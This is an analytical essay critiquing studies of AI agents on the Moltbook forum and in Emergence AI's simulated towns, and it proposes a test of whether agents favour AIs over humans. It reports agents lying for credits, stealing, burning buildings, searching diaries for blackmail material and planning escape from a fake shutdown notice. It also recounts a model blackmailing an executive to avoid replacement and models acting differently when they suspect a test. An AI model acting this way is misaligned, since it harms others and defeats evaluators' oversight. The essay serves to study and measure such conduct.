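Li's rule counts a topic as human-seeded if its first author posted irregularly or if its share of posts more than halved after the outage. Hostility to humans meets only the second test. Li reasons that hostile posts mostly disappeared when people had to log their agents back in. However, talk of "my human" also fell, almost fourfold, and he attributes that to a disruption to the platform's own suggestions, which had invited agents to share how they had helped "your human". Topics on a new forum also lose popularity over time. Hostile posts were rare even before the outage, at 0.43 per cent, and fell to 0.06 per cent after it.

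The keyword searches are another weak point. The list for hostility includes "humans are", which would catch a post saying that humans are asleep. The first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the agents ran on trained language models, which write such posts easily. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent asked to post on Moltbook would naturally produce something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction ideas about AI. If so, an agent could write about a religion or post a manifesto without being hostile or being asked to do so.

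### What the outage can show

Li checked whether accounts with irregular timing also posted more of the content he expected from human prompting, such as advertising and reports of a completed task. They hardly did (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Timing also did not match the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals measure separate kinds of human influence. That may be right, but the results would look the same if timing had little to do with human influence.

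The main evidence for the method therefore comes from the outage, when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login credentials. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to mean that agents under close human control returned first.

Every kind of agent needed a human to restart it, though. The early returns show which agents had owners who watched the site closely, but those owners may have logged their agents back in within the hour and then let them post without direction. Elsewhere, Li explains a high share of regular accounts after the restart by saying that autonomous agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before people did. This contradicts the argument from the first six hours.

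The outage may also have created the irregularity that it is supposed to confirm. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 gaps before the outage and 20 after, and one gap of 44 hours in the middle:

average gap = (40 × 4 + 44) / 41 = 4.98 hours

standard deviation = √[(40 × 4² + 44²) / 41 − 4.98²] = 6.17 hours

CoV = 6.17 / 4.98 = 1.24

This perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. Accounts that returned quickly were presumably more likely than most to have posted before the outage, so more of them would have the long gap in their records. This could explain some or all of the difference between 87.7 and 36.9 per cent. The outage can't explain all the apparent human influence, because only 9.2 per cent of accounts looked autonomous in the days before the restart. Li has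 published his code and derived data, so other researchers could repeat the calculation without the outage.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The 36.9 per cent baseline doesn't match the 54.8 per cent that Li reports for irregular accounts, and the start and end times in his methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44. He says that he wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and that errors may remain.

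### Irregular agents and punctual people

Even without an outage, an agent can look irregular because it doesn't post every time it wakes. If it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, then

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, which counts as unclear. To score below 0.5, it has to post more than three quarters of the time, so Li's test for autonomy favours agents that post whether or not they have found anything interesting. An agent that responds to events could post several times on a busy day and then stay silent for two days, which would raise its score above 1 without any human help.

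People can also schedule posts. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the second comment typically came 12 seconds after the first. Li attributes this to one person using a script to flood the forum.

The accounts that Li classifies as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent that wakes every four hours has only six chances a day to post, and posting twice at one waking would make the gaps between its posts uneven. Many of these accounts must have followed some other schedule, which an owner could have set for an agent or written into a spam script.

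### How much of a post comes from a person

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Huamani that Moltbook probably contained human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that a human had chosen. The degree of human influence varies more than these three categories show, and it affects what a hostile post could reveal.

| What the person decides | Likely timing | What a hostile post reflects |
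|---|---|---|
| Every word | Irregular, unless scheduled | The person's aims or sense of humour |
| The topic of this post | Irregular, unless scheduled | The person's choice and the model's willingness to write it |
| The agent's persona and standing rules | Regular | How the model plays the part it was given |
| Only that the agent should join | Regular | The model's habits and the platform's suggestions |

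At best, Li's method detects the cases in the first two rows. OpenClaw owners describe their agents in text files, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner who writes "you resent your human masters" and never touches the agent again will get hostile posts at regular intervals.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put agents on Moltbook with rules the researchers had written. One set grants "FULL autonomy" and adds that it is "better to engage than stay silent". An agent with those rules chooses its own topics, but it was instructed to be independent and to engage, so its eagerness to talk isn't evidence of a taste for company. The advantage of this approach is that the researchers know each agent's instructions, which an observer of the whole forum can't find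 out.

### What survives of MoltNet

While Li looked for people behind the accounts, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treated all 148,335 accounts in its data as AI agents and compared their behaviour with that of humans. The study covered about a million posts and three million comments from the forum's first month. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also assumes that the accounts are all AI agents, stating that no human users are in the interaction loop.

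Feng and colleagues' descriptions of the forum hold whether humans or AIs wrote the posts. Nearly two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9 per cent of the pairs of accounts that interacted commented on each other's posts. Li found a similarly low figure of 1.1 per cent. Moltbook had very little conversation, which makes claims that agents were organising against humans less plausible.

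Their claims about motives are much less secure. They found that accounts, especially popular ones, posted more after their best-rated post than before it, and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. But an owner who sees a post succeed may tell the agent to write more. Votes may also have had no effect on anyone. If early posts had less competition for votes, an account's best-rated post would tend to come early, and most of its other posts would come after it.

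Feng and colleagues also compared each account's posts with its description of itself. Only 5.8 per cent of posts passed a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of randomly matched pairs would pass, so an account's description was almost no help in predicting its posts. They interpret this as weak attachment to a persona. But an owner who describes an agent as a philosopher and then uses it to collect tokens would produce the same mismatch, and 57 per cent of all the posts in their data were commands in a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. On 9 February the figure reached 96 per cent.

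The finding that agents enforce community norms has a similar problem. In communities unrelated to trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the scheme and classified 305 of them as complaints, including "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a data format). These complaints could have been written by the agents' human owners rather than by the agents.

The most reliable result is that open conflict was rarer than in human communities and accounts tended to withdraw from hostile exchanges. People who pose as agents to get attention have more reason to add to conflict than to reduce it, so they probably didn't cause the calm. Feng and colleagues also found that later conflict was more likely in threads with early conflict, which they call contagion. A divisive topic could produce the same pattern without accounts copying each other.

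### Later studies and the forum since then

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active accounts in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). As on human forums, a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in posts faded with time. But upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments, which is not the case on human forums. These patterns describe the crowd as a whole, so either a mixture of people, scripts and agents or agents alone could produce them.

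*Form Without Function* (2026) uses a better test than timing. It examines how agents' behavior changed when the platform changed its instructions to them. Posting volume, comment rates, upvotes and spam all shifted, so the study attributes them to the instructions. A flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so the study attributes those to the models. This second attribution is less certain, because the tone and vocabulary could also come from owners' own files, which may not have changed when the platform's did. Still, the models are the more likely source, since thousands of separate owners would have had to request the same habits.

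In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve easily but a person would struggle to solve in time, although a person can have a model solve it. Meta bought the company in March. According to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, a Meta executive praised Moltbook's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". By 1 October, the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, 7.3 per cent of them verified in this way.

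That count comes from *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame's analysis of 24,538 posts. The ten most active accounts wrote 52 per cent of the sampled posts between June and September, up from 6 per cent when the site went viral. Mentions of Crustafarianism fell from 16.7 to 0.7 per cent of posts and talk of consciousness from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent. Li found Crustafarianism in only 0.5 per cent of early posts, so these figures depend heavily on the sample and the keywords. The religion was still declining months after owners could log back in, so its decline after the outage is weaker evidence that people had been sustaining it.

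Three of the accounts that Exame examined posted at very regular intervals of about three minutes. By Li's measure they would be among the most autonomous on the site, but Exame points out that regular timing shows that an account is automated, not who chose its content. In Exame's sample of comments, 651 seemed to expose instructions or drafts by accident. Some began with a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment, which shows that the model was following a request but not who wrote the request.

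## Simulated towns and agents that may know they are being tested

Researchers running a simulation decide who takes part and can record every action, whereas on Moltbook nobody could be sure who had written a post. Jacob Cannell proposed in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that developers use sealed simulations to test whether an AI is altruistic before they release it. His proposal depends on the agents not knowing they are in a simulation.

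### Altruism in a sealed world

Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and Cannell thinks human-level AI is probably more dangerous than either. He would put small societies of AI agents into situations where one agent's choice matters a great deal to the others. Human judges would score the choices and could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

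In the most ambitious version, agents grow up in a fantasy world until one of them gains enough magical power to decide everyone's fate. That agent can then sacrifice itself to resurrect and empower the others, or rule forever at their expense. The developers could copy the other agents out of several of these worlds and ask them which world they would like to live in. The other agents would probably favor worlds where the powerful agent was altruistic.

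An agent that believes its life is a test and that kindness will be rewarded has a selfish reason to be kind, so its behavior is poor evidence of altruism. Cannell therefore wants the agents to live in low-tech worlds and never come across ideas such as computers or simulations. Their religions would also need careful design, because belief in a god who rewards altruism would give them the same selfish reason. Judges could try to read an agent's real reasons from its mind, but he expects this to take too many resources to do for every important decision.

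Current language models can't meet this condition because they were trained on a great deal of text about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. A developer would have to train a new model on text that leaves out these subjects. Cannell accepts this because he wants to test a design for a mind rather than one finished mind. If a design succeeded, the developer would use it to train a second agent with full knowledge of the real world. But the second agent would know that developers test AIs, so the first agent's kindness is uncertain evidence of how the second would behave.

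The size of the simulation is another difficulty. A simulated village might expose an agent that is cruel to its neighbours, but it is a poor test of how the agent would treat distant strangers. Cannell proposes saving computing power by simulating in detail only what the agents observe. Simple characters could fill out the population, but an agent that treats them as objects may just have noticed that they have no minds.

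The agents might also suffer, and they would have been deceived about their whole lives. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible and archiving the agents so that someone can revive them later.

### Five towns without people

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns run by Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents. Each town started with ten AI agents, had no human residents and ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

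Each agent had a name, a role and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and voting. It started with three credits. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if their energy reached zero. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal them.

Each agent's prompt included the name of the model it ran on. The prompt also listed the other residents' names, locations and rough wealth, but not their models, so agents in the mixed town would have had to work out which model each of the others ran on.

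The results below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's announcement of May 2026. The company ran each kind of town several times and published one representative run of each.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
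| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, so both had about 46 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime but still died out, because its agents didn't do what they needed to do to survive.

The Claude town's count of zero crimes covers only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, and its agents did lie. Akkil and colleagues compared what agents said with the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of agents begging for credits while hiding the ones they had. The mixed town had seven such cases, Grok's four and Gemini's three. Claude's 18 cases come from only a handful of episodes, since a false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five.

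### Did Claude pick up bad habits?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. It calls this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of the agents around it.

The evidence for this is one episode. Flora, a Gemini agent, had been setting fire to buildings for days and had twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. Akkil and colleagues don't list threats as crimes, so by their definition Kade committed two crimes.

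They attribute 216 of the mixed town's 237 offences to Flora and Mira, another Gemini agent. However, the announcement gives 352 crimes for the same town, and the paper lists 28 acts of arson by Flora in one passage and 56 in another. The exact totals are doubtful, but it is clear enough that the two Claude agents committed very few of the offences.

Kade may have absorbed the town's norms, but there are at least three other explanations.

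| Explanation | Whom a Claude agent would harm | What should happen in other towns |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts others' norms | Anyone, including agents that never harmed it | It stays aggressive after moving to a peaceful town |
| It defends itself or retaliates | Only agents that harmed it or its friends | It reacts the same way to an aggressor that also runs on Claude |
| It is short of credits | Whoever has credits to take | It steals when poor, however peaceful its neighbours |
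| Chance | No particular pattern | Some all-Claude towns have similar episodes |

Retaliation is the best explanation for Kade's theft. Kade's threat listed the fires Flora had set, and Flora was Kade's only victim. Stealing from Flora wouldn't put out a fire, so the theft looks more like revenge than self-defence, although an agent with no credits can't recharge. A shortage of credits may also have contributed, and Kade's balance that day would help show whether it did.

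Chance is harder to dismiss than it looks. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had one such episode in 8,168 actions. Kade's counterpart in the Claude town took 1,826 actions. If the other nine residents were about as active, that town had about 18,000 actions, and at the same rate one would expect 2.2 episodes. The chance of seeing none would be

e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11

So the all-Claude town would have been entirely peaceful about one time in nine even if neighbours made no difference. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from a single episode.

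Akkil and colleagues have better evidence that a town's mix of models matters. Offences made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in a Grok-only town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. They suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but this is hard to reconcile with their description elsewhere of the mixed town's Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority".

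Something other than norms may explain the drop in crime. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and the feud spread. A Grok agent with fewer neighbours who hit back would commit fewer crimes even if its own inclinations hadn't changed.

Honesty changed in the opposite direction from the one expected from drift. Claude agents told none of the 12 lies that the researchers confirmed in the mixed town, even though they had told the most lies in their own town.

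Crime in the mixed town also levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could reflect growing restraint. Emergence AI's simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died. Mira, one of the two main offenders, cast the deciding vote to remove itself.

To test whether Kade was retaliating or had picked up norms from other models, researchers could put a scripted arsonist into an all-Claude town. If the residents took revenge, Kade's behaviour could be explained without influence from other models. Researchers could also copy Kade, with its memories, into a peaceful town and see whether it threatened or robbed residents who hadn't harmed it. The platform can already simulate a rogue agent, so the first test should be fairly easy to run.

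### Crimes on the menu

Theft in these towns was a tool in the same list as hugging and voting, so an agent didn't have to think of stealing and find a way to do it, as a thief in a real town would. One call took all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and sent the thief home to hide. The tool's description included a warning that this was a criminal act and that the victim would know who had done it.

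The description of the arson tool went further, limiting its use to cases where "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that uses the tool may be playing the role of an arsonist because the prompt described one. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas".

The rules also rewarded some violence. Every agent had to maintain its level of influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, along with kissing, hugging and writing good blog posts. The prompt also stated that physical violence was criminal. An agent could reasonably conclude that punching was a legitimate move that carried a penalty.

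Some roles also encouraged conflict. In the prompt, Anchor, the conflict mediator, had instructions to use "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and Flora had instructions to use its resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Lovely's role was to be the town's memory and conscience. In the mixed town, Lovely ran on Claude and Flora on Gemini, so part of the difference between them could come from their roles rather than their models.

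The roles were the same in every town, so they can't explain why ten Claude agents committed no crimes and ten Gemini agents committed hundreds. That contrast is good evidence that the models respond differently to these tools and instructions, but much weaker evidence of how often they would steal without a tool built for it. A run with neutral tool descriptions and no influence points for punching would show how much of the violence came from those descriptions and rewards.

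### Eight towns under attack

Emergence AI began a second series on 29 June 2026, with newer models and eight towns. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot*, a Hungarian news report, describes the series. Seven towns each ran on one model (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth ran on a mix. These towns had no human residents either, but this time the researchers interfered from outside three times.

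On day 4, the researchers sent the agents scam messages promising free credits to anyone who ran some code. In the Gemini town, one agent used the code to raise its own balance. Three days later it burned down the bank. It explained that this would make the system create new money, which is roughly what the scam page had suggested. An observer who saw only the fire might have called it hostility. Another agent had identified the scam within minutes and warned the town, but later copied the scammer's style to get money out of its neighbours.

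On day 10, a fake notice from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. Every town reacted before checking whether this was true. The Gemini agents planned to escape to a parallel world that didn't exist. The DeepSeek agents found within three hours that no such law had been passed, yet over the next five days they referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had published the correction.

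On day 13, a tool that let anyone search the others' private diaries appeared in five public places, with a statement that the data came from a hack. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, and one of them ran 140 of those. One Qwen agent announced that it wouldn't read other agents' notes, then read them six times, looking for secrets and blackmail material. Nobody in the GPT town read anyone else's notes, and one resident promised on the public noticeboard not to look for blackmail material.

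The GPT agents may have respected their neighbours' privacy, or they may have suspected a test. A stolen diary search that appears all over town, labelled as stolen, looks very much like a test, and an agent that thought it was being tested would have had good reason to behave well and say so in public.

### How often models recognise a test

Several studies have measured how well models can tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better when the transcript showed an agent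 carrying out a task than when it showed a chat, so tests in simulated towns, where agents carry out tasks, may be easier for models to recognise.

Models also remark, without being asked, that they may be being tested. An automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found such remarks in about 13 per cent of transcripts, according to the system card (2025), the safety report Anthropic published with the model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many of these remarks in early testing that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

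An agent can behave very differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

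That comparison doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour. A model already inclined to blackmail might convince itself that the situation was real, or something about some runs might have made both the belief and the blackmail more likely. Anthropic's researchers got better evidence by suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being tested, which increased its misbehaviour in some tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) also reports causal evidence that awareness of a test makes OpenAI models less likely to act covertly.

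In a simulated town, though, an agent that suspects the town isn't real could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. It may behave better if it thinks the town is a safety test. If it thinks the town is a game, it may burn down a library because no real one is harmed, much as some models in LieCraft lied more in the fantasy setting. The same suspicion could have affected both Claude's zero and Gemini's 683, if the two models drew different conclusions about what was expected of them.

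### The PIMMUR principles

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, reviewed around 40 studies of simulated societies and set out six requirements that many of them failed to meet:

- Profile: agents should differ from one another.
- Interaction: they should really affect one another.
- Memory: they should remember what has happened.
- Minimal control: the prompt shouldn't dictate the outcome.
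- Unawareness: agents shouldn't be able to work out what the experiment is testing.
- Realism: researchers should compare the results with data on real people, not just with a simplified theory.

To check unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Qwen-3 the instructions from earlier studies. When asked, the models correctly identified the experiment about half the time, but this doesn't show that they recognised it while taking part. When the researchers repeated five studies under conditions that met all six principles, the reported social effects often failed to appear. The reruns changed several things at once, so recognition may be only part of the reason. Some of the original results could have come from agents repeating a known experiment, as may have happened with the boarding-school pupils.

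Emergence AI's towns do well on the first three principles because the agents had different roles, dealt with each other constantly and kept records of past events. The towns do worse on minimal control because of the stage directions and the influence points. They also had no human town for comparison. As for unawareness, each agent read at the start of its prompt that it was an AI in "Emergence World, an agent civilization", and the agents could search the internet.

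Emergence AI reports that agents recognised that other worlds existed and tried to interact with those worlds. Mira treated the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its noticeboard posts could influence what they thought. Mira clearly understood that people were watching, but its behaviour doesn't show that it knew what the researchers were measuring.

### Why silence proves little

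Most agents never mention a test, and it is tempting to treat those runs as uncontaminated. Suppose that a model recognises a test in half of its runs and mentions this in one fifth of the runs where it does. A researcher would find a remark in 10 per cent of runs. Among the remaining 90 per cent, the share in which the model had recognised the test would be

(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.9 = 0.44

Discarding the runs in which models remark on the test would therefore reduce the share of aware runs only from 50 to 44 per cent. It could also bias the remaining runs if models tend to mention the test when they are about to behave differently because of it.

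A model's written reasoning can omit much of what affects its choices, and some models write none. The Grok agents in the first series ran on a version that doesn't reason before it acts. The town prompt also told every agent not to mention its "inner workings" in its speech or thoughts, which may have discouraged remarks about being in a simulation.

Asking agents whether they think they are being tested suggests a test, just as asking people whether their partner is an AI makes them wonder. Researchers can avoid affecting the original run by asking a copy of the agent that takes no further part in the town. But this measures what the agent concludes when someone raises the possibility. The agent in the town may never have considered it, or may have considered it and written nothing down.

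## Designing a test whose results can be interpreted

To find out whether an AI agent favours other AIs over humans, a developer needs a test that measures the agent's choices and includes real people. Most experiments with real people have studied how the people chose, and most experiments on AI agents' choices had no real people in them.

In this design, each world has ten players: five people, three copies of the agent under test, and two agents running on another company's model. All play under invented names. In each of ten rounds, every player receives 10 points and the names of two other players, and divides the points among the three of them. After the tenth round, each player makes a few more decisions.

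The organiser pays people for their points. AI agents can't spend money, so in half of the worlds their points go to a person outside the game, and in the other half nobody gets them. If the agent being tested gives AIs less only in the worlds where nobody gets their points, it is probably avoiding waste.

### Labels and recordings

In sixty worlds, the organiser randomly assigns five "human" labels and five "AI" labels to the ten players, regardless of whether each player is human or an AI. Players see everyone's label except their own. In another sixty worlds, nobody has a label. The unlabelled players need separate worlds because one blank among nine labels would attract attention. All players agree beforehand that some of what they read may be false.

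On average, half of the players marked "AI" and half of those marked "human" are people. The two groups should play alike at first, so any early difference in how the agent treats them comes from the label. Later differences are less certain to come from the label, because players who have been treated badly may become stingy.

Recordings solve that problem. The organiser takes the log of an unlabelled world just before the final decisions and gives it to fresh copies of the agent. Some copies see a partner marked "human", some see the same partner marked "AI", and some see no label. Only the label differs between the three versions. Doing this with one person's record and one AI's record gives six versions, and comparing the two records under the same label shows the effect of the partner's behaviour. The AI's record should come from the other company's model. Otherwise, an apparent liking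 for AIs could be a liking for the agent's own style.

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) used recordings for a similar purpose in *To Mask or to Mirror*. Groups of four people discussed a survival task and elected a leader, identified either by their names and pronouns or by animal aliases such as "Bear". AI agents playing the same people then read the recorded discussions and voted. Qian and colleagues didn't let the agents hold their own discussions, because in trials the agents' discussions went in directions that the human discussions never took.

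Everyone had also done the task alone, so the researchers knew who the best leader would have been and could measure how much a biased vote hurt the group's performance. The ten-player test can copy this by fixing how much each recorded partner returns, so that choosing an AI over a human lowers the agent's score by a known number of points.

### Measuring identity beliefs

The organiser also needs to know whether the agent thought each partner was a human or an AI, but asking during the game would prompt everyone to start looking for AIs. Psychologists have faced a similar problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 report by Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could say what the experimenter was testing.

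Twenty extra worlds therefore serve only to measure beliefs. Each stops without warning after a randomly chosen round, the players say what they think the others are, and the game doesn't resume. In the main worlds, people answer after their last decision. If the two sets of answers are similar for the same stage of the game, waiting until after the last decision to ask is probably safe. A separate copy of the agent can answer at any point.

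The question should ask for the probability that a partner is an AI, since "not sure" answers are hard to use. Suppose the agent gives h points to a partner it is certain is human, d more to one it is certain is an AI, and amounts in proportion in between. A partner it considers an AI with probability p then gets h + pd. If these probabilities average p_A for real AIs and p_H for real humans,

observed gap = (p_A − p_H) × d

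If the average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2d, the same as at a recognition rate of 0.6. The same formula works for labels. If the agent gives players marked "AI" an average probability of 0.85 and players marked "human" 0.15, the gap is 0.7d, even though the labels are unrelated to the players' real identities. Favouritism is therefore easier to detect in the labelled worlds.

The formula fails if the agent treats everyone as human until it is nearly certain they are not. The participants in Dvorak and colleagues' games seemed to do this when their partners had no label.

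### Choices that separate motives

A single generous choice can have several motives, so the final decisions have to differ in ways that would make each motive lead to a different set of choices. In the table, the two partners have treated the agent equally well in every column except the last. In that column, the agent invests its points in one of them, and the human has a record of returning more.

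| What the agent wants | Private, game over | Public, game over | Private, same partners next round | Private investment, human pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points (selfishness) | Keeps everything | Keeps everything | Gives if it expects repayment | Picks the human |
| To repay kindness (reciprocity) | Gives both the same | Gives both the same | Gives both the same | Picks the human |
| To look good (reputation) | Keeps everything | Gives both the same | Gives enough to impress them | Picks the human |
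| AIs to do well (favouritism) | Gives the AI more | Gives the AI more, unless it hides this | Gives the AI more | Picks the AI if the loss is small |

The last column also measures how strong the favouritism is. The organiser can raise the human's payback one point at a time until the agent switches. An agent that gives up one point to favour an AI is much less worrying than one that gives up eight.

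Most agents will have several motives and make mistakes. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated motives and mistakes together for three open-weight models in three games. They varied the payoffs and the partner's strategy over 500 scenarios per game, and ran 100 of these ten times each to measure how much a model's choices varied under identical conditions. Their statistical model gave weights to the agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also allowed for short-sighted planning, repeating the previous move and random slips. Without those allowances, it predicted new choices less well. The ten-player test could use the same method with an extra weight for partners the agent believes are AIs.

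### What a cost changes

Chen's results show how much a test's conclusion can depend on its design, though the groups contained no humans. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divided points for ten rounds. Each agent then made a series of decisions without remembering its other decisions. These decisions came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see its log of the ten rounds.

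The agent had to give away all 10 points in one version of these decisions and could keep some in the other. The table shows how many points of favouritism came from the group label alone and how many more the ten rounds of history added.

| Model | Label, costless | Label, costly | History, costless | History, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
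| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A researcher who used only the costless version would conclude that GPT-4.1-mini responds to labels and hardly learns from experience, but the costly version suggests the opposite. Chen points out that in the costless version, many models already gave their own group nearly everything because of the label, so experience could hardly increase that share.

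The version in which agents give away their own points also has a weakness. The gap between what an agent gives its own group and what it gives the other group depends on how much it gives in total. Without a history, the models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, and after ten rounds nearly all of them kept fewer than 3. Suppose an agent without a history keeps 7 points and gives its own group the other 3, for a gap of 3. After ten rounds it keeps 1 and gives its group 9, for a gap of 9. The gap triples, although the agent's own group received every point it gave away both times. Some of the effect of history on the gap could therefore come from greater generosity, so a test should report the share of given points that went to each group as well as the gap.

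The ten-player test should include two of Chen's other controls. After ten rounds, agents still favoured members of their own group when the labels were hidden, a pattern that earlier research had treated as a lasting bias. But when Chen gave the same candidates new names, the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, so the agents had been recognising individuals. Some of the final decisions in the ten-player test should therefore involve renamed partners, and others should involve newcomers about whom the agent knows only the label.

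In the second control, each candidate's own record conflicted with its group's. Each group had favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's group had been stingy to the agent, while the outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and the four smallest gave more to their own group. In a society of humans and AIs, the same control would pair a stingy AI with a generous human.

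Chen also found a reason not to rely on what agents say about their loyalties. When a rival group had been mistreating the agents' group and a neutral third group was available, no agent running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it would leave. But all of them gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when offered the chance.

### How many worlds

Players in the same world react to one another, so 600 players don't provide 600 independent results. If ρ is the correlation between two players in the same world, n players in worlds of m are worth

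n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The denominator is the design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends for trials that assign whole classes or hospital departments to a treatment. With sixty worlds of ten and ρ = 0.3,

600 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 162

Doubling the number of players in each world raises the effective sample size only to 179, while doubling the number of worlds raises it to 324. If everyone in a world behaved identically, the 600 players would provide only as much information as 60 independent players.

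A pilot study would have to check the assumed 0.3. That figure is well above the 0.01 to 0.10 that the guide gives as typical in medical education, but players who copy each other's generosity will be more alike than students on the same course.

Putting both labels in every world helps with part of this. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) showed that clustering can raise or lower a study's power, depending on how the groups being compared are spread over the clusters. If one world is more generous than another, the difference cancels when the organiser compares AI-labelled and human-labelled players within each world. But a difference in favouritism remains if one world drifts into favouring AIs and another doesn't, so the relevant ρ is the correlation between agents' favouritism scores.

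Only three players per world are copies of the agent under test. Those 180 copies are worth

180 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 112

independent agents, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average favouritism of

(1.96 + 0.84) / √112 = 0.26 standard deviations

This assumes the agent fully believes the labels. In the unlabelled worlds, with a recognition rate of 0.6, the observed effect is a fifth of the true one. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that fraction, so the organiser would need 25 times as many worlds, or 1,500 worlds and 7,500 people. Sixty unlabelled worlds are still useful for measuring how well the agent recognises people and whether it treats them differently because of how they play.

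With only one world per model, the organiser can't measure how much results vary by chance between worlds. Giving a thousand copies of the agent the same log shows precisely how it responds to that log, but still provides evidence from only one world. For this reason, Chen reduced every comparison to one value per group of agents.

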